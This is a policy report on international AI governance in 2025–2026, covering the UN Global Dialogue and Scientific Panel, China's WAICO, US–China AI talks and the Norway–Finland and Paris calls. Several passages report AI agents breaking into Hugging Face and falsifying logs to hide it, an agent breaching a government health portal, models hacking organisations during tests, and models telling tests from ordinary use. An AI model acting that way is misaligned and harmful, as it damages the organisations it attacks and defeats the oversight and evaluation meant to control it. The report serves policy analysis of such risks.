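Frontier AI is not on the list, though any government could raise it under the first topic. The discussions' stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides.

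Both the Dialogue and the panel may cover only non-military uses of AI. Negotiators added this limit in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* describes a separate Assembly resolution that covers military AI and excludes civilian uses. This division is awkward for frontier models, because a company may sell the same model to a hospital and an army, but it probably made agreement easier. The Council of Europe convention also excludes national defence, and the Paris summit's statement covered only civil uses.

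The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards, which governments do not negotiate or approve. Diplomats need weeks to draft even a short declaration, and the resolution gives the Dialogue two days. The resolution leaves efforts to agree on wording until 2027.

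### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees may not serve. The final resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality, which prevents American or Chinese researchers from filling the panel, although their countries lead the field. The United Nations' July draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), did not include this limit.

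More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass without asking for a vote.

The panel elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. It had only three months to write its first report, which it called preliminary and presented in Geneva on the first day of the Dialogue. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarise the findings:

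- The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.
- The amount of software work that AI agents can do is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind.
- Chatbots that flatter their users and agree with them have links to severe mental health harms.
- The divide between countries comes from unequal power to influence how AI develops, as well as from unequal access to it.

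The panel also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This is a reason for precaution, but the panel did not recommend any. The resolution requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its evidence.

Much of the panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which also makes no recommendations. The panel covers more subjects, including culture, child safety and the environment, and its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, which gives it a formal channel to governments. It plans thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments work. The brief on governance could be the most useful for anyone drafting rules, because the panel could compare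 voluntary promises with laws without telling governments which to choose.

### Who came to Geneva

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first Dialogue. In their summary, they counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE.

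Other counts differ. On the first day Tammsaar spoke of 170 countries and more than 4,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives similar figures. But the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which covers an event with the co-chairs just after the meeting, gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Some figures may count people who registered and others people who attended. Tanner and colleagues describe the Dialogue as the first AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part, but on the co-chairs' count about 30 were absent.

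Nobody has published the number of countries that were new to international talks on AI, but the available figures give a minimum. The advisory body had found 75 countries in at least one of its seven initiatives. If the 163 delegations all came from UN members, at least 88 of them represented countries that the body had counted as left out in 2024. Some of these countries had since joined a summit text, but at least 73 of the delegations came from countries that had not endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Attending a discussion commits a government to less than endorsing a text does, so the attendance and endorsement totals measure different degrees of commitment.

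### What governments and others wanted

The co-chairs had begun consultations in January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Over half came from Asia and Africa, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies, academics and civil society, put safety first.

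This result matters for binding rules, because only governments can make them. It also fits the priorities that India had set in New Delhi.

**The United States** sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Her message matched the one Michael Kratsios had delivered in New Delhi five months earlier. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, wrote that the United States had stayed outside the Dialogue or on its edge. "On its edge" is more accurate, because the country took part at working level but sent no minister.

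Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department, spoke for the EU. He wanted a credible, independent scientific basis for decisions and warned against a race to the bottom.

Coverage by China's state news agency gives some indication of the government's priorities, though it is weaker evidence than a speech. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) emphasised the digital divide, technological cooperation and the billions of people without access to AI. It reported appeals to protect women and children from abuse but no warning about loss of control. At the AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency held in Geneva the same week, a Chinese government research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. China is outside the network of AI safety institutes,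 so it has a reason to promote such work elsewhere.

Developing countries usually coordinate their positions at the UN through the Group of 77 (G77), which now has more than 130 members. The South Centre, a smaller intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for funding and measurable progress. Its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls on governments to carry out their existing commitments and help the Global South build its own capacity.

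Costa Rica made one of the more practical proposals, called "minimal viable interoperability" in a United Nations transcript. Before the next Dialogue, governments would agree on shared terms, comparable classes of risk, consistent documentation, ways to exchange incident reports, and methods for evaluating AI in several languages. Later they might accept one another's tests and audits. A shared definition of a "serious incident" would be voluntary, but any binding rule on incidents would need one, because two governments can currently each report a "serious incident" and mean different things by it.

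The Secretary-General, António Guterres, named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities. He proposed a pledge on child safety, wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030, and supported a global fund for AI. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told reporters that the UN would set up the fund before the second Dialogue, but she could not give an amount.

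### Four areas of convergence

The co-chairs' summary lists four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. Three of them closely follow the meeting's themes.

| Theme of the discussion | Area of convergence |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | AI can help development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access |
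| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries benefit, so investment and shared technology are essential |
| Human rights | Governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the compatibility of approaches | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to make approaches more compatible |

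On the last theme, the co-chairs found convergence on compatible approaches and international cooperation, but none on safety and security. The four areas do not mention frontier AI, loss of control, biological or cyber attacks, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, or model testing. The only dangers they mention are AI's risks in general and, more specifically, harms to children.

Safe AI was nonetheless one of four themes on the programme, and the panel told the meeting that methods of control were falling behind. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a Brookings discussion later that month credited the panel with taking the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security. But the co-chairs did not identify the scientists' concern as a point on which governments were converging.

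The Geneva summary is vaguer about severe risks than the Bletchley Declaration, even though no government could veto its wording. The co-chairs were looking for common ground among countries with very different concerns, and more of those countries share an interest in access to AI than in the behaviour of frontier models.

### Criticism and the organisers' answers

Five civil society coalitions published a joint assessment on 31 July, before the summary appeared. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) welcomes the Dialogue as a beginning but complains that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, and that governments and other participants rarely spoke to each other directly. The coalitions also wanted basic organisational improvements, including help with visas for people from the Global South and at least two weeks' notice of any change to a panel.

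They also called for the Dialogue to prepare "binding public accountability standards" for everyone involved in making and using AI. They argued that the co-chairs' summary should list uses that call for a ban or a moratorium, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They proposed a precautionary approach as the basis for all AI development. None of these demands is among the four areas of convergence.

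Aneja and Gupta object more fundamentally that another forum adds little, because researchers and campaigners had already documented many of the harms under discussion. They think the UN lacks the legal authority to turn the Dialogue into enforceable commitments. They also question the assumption that more access to AI is good for poorer countries, since it leaves open which companies profit. They want the Dialogue to separate problems that need more discussion from those with ample evidence, and to set expectations for companies on the latter, such as compulsory disclosure. They also want it to give regulators practical tools, such as standards for public purchasing.

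At the press conference on the first day, a reporter asked the organisers whether anything concrete would come of the meeting (United Nations, *Media stakeout*, 2026). López replied that the summary and the panel's report would be the foundation for what member states decide in 2027. She also pointed to an AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and others list projects they could link. Tammsaar said they could not do everything in two days, the limit the Assembly had set.

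Although Baerbock heads the UN body in which every member state has a seat, she said that nobody had to wait for all 193 members to agree on a global structure, because progress at the UN had always needed alliances of countries willing to go first. Her example was India's response to Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make fake nude images of women and girls. She said that India made clear the app could not operate in its market with this feature, and that the feature was soon gone. Such pressure is less useful to a small country, because a company loses less by leaving its market.

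### New York in 2027 and the route to negotiated rules

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027 under new co-chairs, who must also hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These consultations are the only part of the mandate that could produce a text agreed by governments themselves. The understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

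Negotiators had considered a firmer version. The United Nations draft of July 2025 provided for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration", which companies and other organisations could also have endorsed. Six weeks later, the text provided for consultations instead of negotiations and no longer included a declaration. The loss was limited because a declaration would not have been binding either. However, a declaration is a recognised type of document, and a government that blocks one has to do so in view of the others, while consultations can end with a few general sentences.

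In January 2026 the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from New York University, had proposed that the Dialogue go further and work towards a roadmap for global governance. Governments and the Scientific Panel would develop a common framework for testing frontier models, to be set out in an annex. The resolution does not rule out such a framework as a subject for the common understandings. Costa Rica's list would be an easier place to start, because governments would agree on how to describe risks before agreeing on what to do about them.

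The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. The resolution provides for annual meetings, but it names venues only for 2026 and 2027 and lets the Assembly decide at the review whether both bodies should continue. Participants in the Brookings discussion took this to mean that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session. They doubted that the Assembly would produce much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download.

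Binding rules could come through the UN General Assembly rather than the Dialogue. The Assembly could open negotiations on a treaty at the 2027 review or any later session. It can do this by a vote, which is how it adopted the nuclear test ban treaty over India's objection. The vote on the panel's members suggests that a majority can form despite American objections, although governments give up far less by appointing 40 scientists than by accepting limits on AI.

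According to the panel's figures, about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers would be outside such a treaty if the United States did not ratify it. The treaty's members could then regulate American developers only in their own markets.

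## China's AI organisation and its talks with the United States

A treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, which together have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose members come mostly from the Global South. China also talks directly to the United States, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about dangerous incidents.

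### From a Chinese proposal to an organisation

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The initiative held that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposed exclusive groups. It also supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

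The Chinese government proposed a new AI organisation on 26 July 2025. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents this as a response to calls from the Global South to narrow the digital divide. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year, Xi said the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community" (Dawn, *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). No country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

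Twenty-nine countries signed the founding treaty that day. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists them all. Supercar Blondie is a motoring and lifestyle site, but its list matches the regional totals that Stan takes from Reuters. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

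| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia and the Middle East (15) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus (4) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
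| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

In November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, one more than these lists contain.

The membership barely overlaps with that of the earlier groups. Only four of the 37 countries in the table endorsed the Bletchley Declaration: Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya. Of the 37, only Kenya helped found the institutes' network, and only Georgia has signed the Council of Europe convention. Pakistan, which had never been on a summit's list, signed on the first day.

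None of the 37 signatories belongs to the G7 or the EU, and India, Singapore and South Korea are also absent. The Chinese accounts list the countries that signed but not those that declined, so an absent country may have refused, hesitated or never been asked. The American position is clearer because the United States opposes regulating AI through any international body.

### A binding charter is not a binding rule on AI

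*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official account of the treaty from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is based in Shanghai and aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body that coordinates communications policy among post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services as another aim. WAICO is not a UN agency, although the 2023 initiative referred to an institution discussed within the UN.

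The ministry's account omits WAICO's organs, its voting rule, its members' obligations and the number of ratifications the treaty needs. These details will determine how much power the organisation has. Any member could block a proposal if decisions require consensus, but majority voting could produce rules that China opposes, which a host government might be reluctant to allow.

Once in force, the treaty will bind the states that have ratified it, but this does not make it a binding rule on AI. The charter of an international organisation typically obliges members to contribute to its budget and recognise its legal status. A government can do both without requiring a company to test a model or stopping it from releasing one. The Council of Europe convention, by contrast, requires its parties to have measures for managing the risks of AI systems.

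An international organisation can make binding rules if its charter gives it the power to do so. The World Health Organization's assembly, for example, can adopt health regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time. Xi's remark about governance rules suggests that China may eventually want something similar for WAICO, but the stated priorities are more modest for now. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the Global South (Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026)). Xi has also promised that China will fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training programmes and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

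Those offers explain why a country without a frontier developer might join. Among the known members, only China has companies near the frontier, and it can already regulate them under its own law. A WAICO rule on frontier models would still let other members complain if China broke it, but it would not cover any developer based in the United States.

China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily (2026). Guo said China was the first country to ratify. China took less than four months, compared with the EU's twenty months for the Council of Europe convention, though China was ratifying its own plan. Xi had announced in July that the organisation had come into being, but Guo still spoke of preparations to set it up.

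### Two groups of partners

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. In a speech the next day, reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he added. His words fit the UN's own Dialogue, which 163 delegations had attended ten days earlier, better than they fit WAICO, which has 38 members.

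The United States has also been gathering partners. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting AI supply chains, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the ten governments will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

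None of the ten is among WAICO's 37 known members. The two groups have different purposes, and neither forbids its members to join the other. But each may find it hard to recruit from the other, because a government that wants American chips may hesitate to join an organisation based in Shanghai, and several WAICO members are under American sanctions.

### The first talks, in 2024

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to technology and said the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

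When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, the UK and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so the new element was China's agreement.

The understanding is short and creates no legal duty. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but sets no limit on how far AI may shape the information behind that decision. If an AI system in an early-warning centre misidentified a satellite launch as an attack, a president who ordered a nuclear strike in response would still control the decision, but would be acting on false information. The two governments also did not agree on any means of verification, which would be difficult because it would require access to some of their most secret systems.

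### The agreement of September 2026

President Trump met Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Chinese and US teams discussed AI during the trade consultations before the Washington summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those discussions as candid, in-depth and constructive.

At the summit the governments agreed to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a communication channel to stop serious AI incidents from escalating. The White House's announcement gave no date for opening the channel, and according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it also remained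 unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share.

The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and reported that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026)). Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, which falls short of agreeing to use it. The difference in wording has little practical effect, but it shows the risk of relying on one government's account of what the other has accepted.

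### What the incident channel would need

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on incidents that hurt people or do great economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close.

Suppose this happens to an American hospital because of an AI agent that a Chinese company was testing. American investigators may at first see only an attack from a Chinese network. Before a warning can reach them, the company has to notice what its agent has done and tell its own government, and Chinese officials have to judge the incident serious enough to report abroad. Somebody in Washington then has to understand the technical details and believe the explanation.

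China and the United States already face obstacles to a first step, notifying each other of serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need to require large AI companies to report such incidents at home. Only then could they agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need technical staff to do so. California requires companies to report incidents, but to the state rather than the federal government. The threshold would also require a shared definition of a serious incident, which Costa Rica had asked all UN members to develop.

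The need for such a channel is real. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. If an agent hides its actions from its developer, any warning to a foreign government will come later. Companies and governments may also delay on purpose, because reporting an incident could reveal what a model can do or how badly its developer had secured it. Triolo thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected such information.

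Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI. The channel suits accidents better because the country responsible has a reason to explain itself. A government that had ordered an attack would have no such reason, and its rival might not believe a denial.

### Shenzhen and after

The week before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). This would be a significant addition because China is outside the institutes' network. But the incident channel was still not working in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

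Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Afterwards, they gave different impressions of what they had agreed about AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans must be involved in any major military operation | AI should always remain under human control |
| Next steps | "Joint guardrails" | Greater cooperation on AI |

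Bessent called the understanding on military AI an important result of the trip and said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If China confirms this, the agreement would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to other forces. But the two sides could still disagree about what counts as a major operation, and about whether a human who approves a plan written by a machine is "involved".

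The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), attributes the words about human control to Xi and says he also called for more coordination against AI's safety risks. Xi's wording is broader than Bessent's because it is not limited to armed forces, but it is also less definite. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found a promise of more cooperation on AI in the Chinese account, but no major breakthrough.

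Trump announced the joint guardrails in Washington on 20 November. He said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race.

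It is unclear whether the exchange promised by November took place. VOA had expected it around the APEC summit, but the reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between the two leaders but no separate session of the dialogue. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Could two states settle more than a large forum?

The argument for direct talks is strongest on frontier models. The United States and China host most of the companies that build them, so the two governments could agree on a rule that would otherwise need the consent of dozens. Each government also has a reason not to regulate alone, because it worries about falling behind the other. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it had the same worry about its competitors. A rule that applied to both countries would let each restrain its companies without giving the other the lead, provided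 that each could verify what the other was doing.

Direct talks can also cover military AI, which most of the wider forums have excluded. American and Chinese leaders have discussed it at least twice. Direct talks may be the only format in which the present American government will accept any rules. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the other APEC leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). The next day he announced guardrails for "the two of us". He seems to object more to large forums setting limits than to the limits themselves.

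The talks have produced little since May 2024: an understanding on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, plans for an incident channel and a promise of guardrails. None of these is a treaty, and none limits what a company may train or release. By this measure the two countries have settled less than the 46 members of the Council of Europe and their partners, who agreed on a text with legal force.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each country sees restraint as a possible loss. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent defended the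 competition while describing the agreement on military AI, arguing that American companies had to keep their lead to protect against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The talks also depend on Trump and Xi personally, and on trade. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but he has two years left in office, and the Geneva talks did not continue after his predecessor left office. The US treasury secretary speaks for the American side on the AI dialogue and has discussed the incident channel with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who is his counterpart in the trade talks. This gives the dialogue senior attention but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs and minerals. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

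McGuire still saw value in talking, because it could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each government to explain how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home. This would help prepare for a rule, but it is far less than advocates of direct talks promise.

Other countries also object that, even if the talks succeeded, they would have no say in a rule made by the United States and China, and it might not protect them. Australia, for example, found that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A channel between the United States and China would not have obliged anyone to warn the Australian government.

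The two governments also cannot control everything by themselves. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in data centres abroad, so a limit on training might need help from the countries that host them. Some Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, and the governments of the countries where people use these models have to deal with the consequences. China is a member of WAICO and takes part in the talks with the United States, but WAICO membership does not give other countries a seat in those talks.

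## Two appeals by national leaders, September and November 2026

Governments outside the talks between the United States and China made two appeals in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, proposing that UN members consider a new international institution. On 9 November President Macron brought governments and companies together behind the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Both texts are political declarations, backed mostly by middle powers, states with diplomatic or industrial weight that do not lead in frontier AI.

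### Break-ins and warnings

The September call refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real computer systems. The best-known case was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent. Days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development.

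Companies were also proposing safety measures. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for frontier models on 14 September, and Anthropic announced on 18 September that it would work with the consultancy Accenture on independent evaluation. OpenAI released safety proposals on the day of the Norwegian and Finnish call. The leaders welcomed "recently launched initiatives" of this kind but did not ask anyone to slow down.

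### What Norway and Finland proposed

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the President of the Republic of Finland, fits on a page and contains three demands.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
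3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes this as a call for binding safety measures. The text of the call does not include the word "binding", and it uses "mandatory" only in the demand addressed to companies. A company can make testing compulsory for its own staff but not for its competitors. That would take a law, which the leaders did not promise to pass. The call also creates no agency and defines no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026).

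The third demand is the most ambitious. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Suppose such an institution existed and had set a threshold for models that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A developer tests a new model and finds that it crosses the threshold. Independent evaluators confirm the result, and the institution calls a meeting of its member states.

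The proposal covers only the meeting. It leaves open whether the states could stop the model's release and what would happen if the developer's own government stayed away. Verification would also be harder than in the nuclear field, because inspectors can measure uranium, while evaluators have to draw out a model's abilities through tests. Some models can now distinguish these tests from ordinary use.

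A French government commission had already recommended a world AI organisation in 2024, but France let the proposal drop. The idea had more support in September 2026, when heads of government backed at least studying it. Seven months earlier, about ninety countries had endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that does not mention safety or risk.

### Who endorsed the September call

The first list has 22 names, representing 20 states and the European Commission. Both the president and the prime minister of Finland are on it.

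| Region | First states to endorse the call |
|---|---|
| Europe (12) | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Türkiye |
| Asia and the Middle East (4) | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa (2) | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America (1) | Canada |
| Pacific (1) | Australia |

No Latin American or Caribbean state was on the list, but it included states from the groups that China and the United States have each been assembling. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had signed the founding treaty of WAICO, China's AI organisation, in July. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined the American declaration on AI supply chains in November. A government could evidently support the call without leaving either group.

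The call stayed open, and 32 states and the European Commission had endorsed it by 20 November. The United States, China, France, the UK, Japan, India and Brazil were absent at the launch. The UK, Japan, India and Brazil do not appear to have joined since. France had not joined by 24 September, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026).

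France's absence stood out because Germany, Spain and other EU partners had joined. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned against reading the absence as opposition to the principle, and the French minister responsible for AI had not commented. ChannelNews suggested that the absent governments might prefer to launch their own text rather than endorse someone else's. France's later actions support this explanation in its case: it called a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI two days after the launch and produced the Paris Call in November. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would rather develop safety standards through the G20, which the UK will chair in 2027.

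UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call. President Trump had vowed on the Saturday before the launch not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and at the UN he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council on 23 September that governments should instead begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He said they should also build systems for evaluation and verification, and agree on common tests and a way to notify one another of incidents. The Norwegian and Finnish plan would require governments to settle the powers of a permanent institution, which gives them more to disagree about. A ban on using AI to design biological weapons would be easier to accept, partly because a treaty already prohibits the weapons.

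### What governments and companies promised in the Paris Call

Macron had announced a related project in June, at the close of the G7 summit in Évian. He wanted "a few democracies" to discuss the risks of AI and define common standards, and expected to finish the work in September, according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*. The November meeting at the Élysée Palace continued the contacts made in Évian. It had about 50 participants, many of them by video, and was no longer limited to democracies, since Bahrain took part and endorsed the result.

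The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color gives a full account of the commitments, which fall partly on governments and partly on the companies that develop frontier models.

| Subject | Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Governments, developers and researchers | A common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks; non-sensitive results in a standard format and a public repository |
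| Evaluation | Developers | Public information on their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks; access for qualified independent experts |
| Incident alerts | All who endorse the text | Better early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible loss of control; a study of a dedicated international mechanism |
| Incident alerts | Governments | Secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers |
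| Shutdown | Developers | Mechanisms for interrupting a model's operation; stronger internal oversight |
| Liability | Governments | Clearer responsibility for large-scale harm, including harm across borders |

*Evaluation.* The framework is to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from autonomous or misaligned models. Ministers described much the same dangers at Seoul, but governments left them out of the next two summit declarations. The public repository could hold testing tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It would help the institutes' network, which the declaration names, to compare methods. But the promise to publish covers only non-sensitive findings. A test showing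 that a model can help someone make a pathogen is probably sensitive, so the public may learn least about the most serious results.

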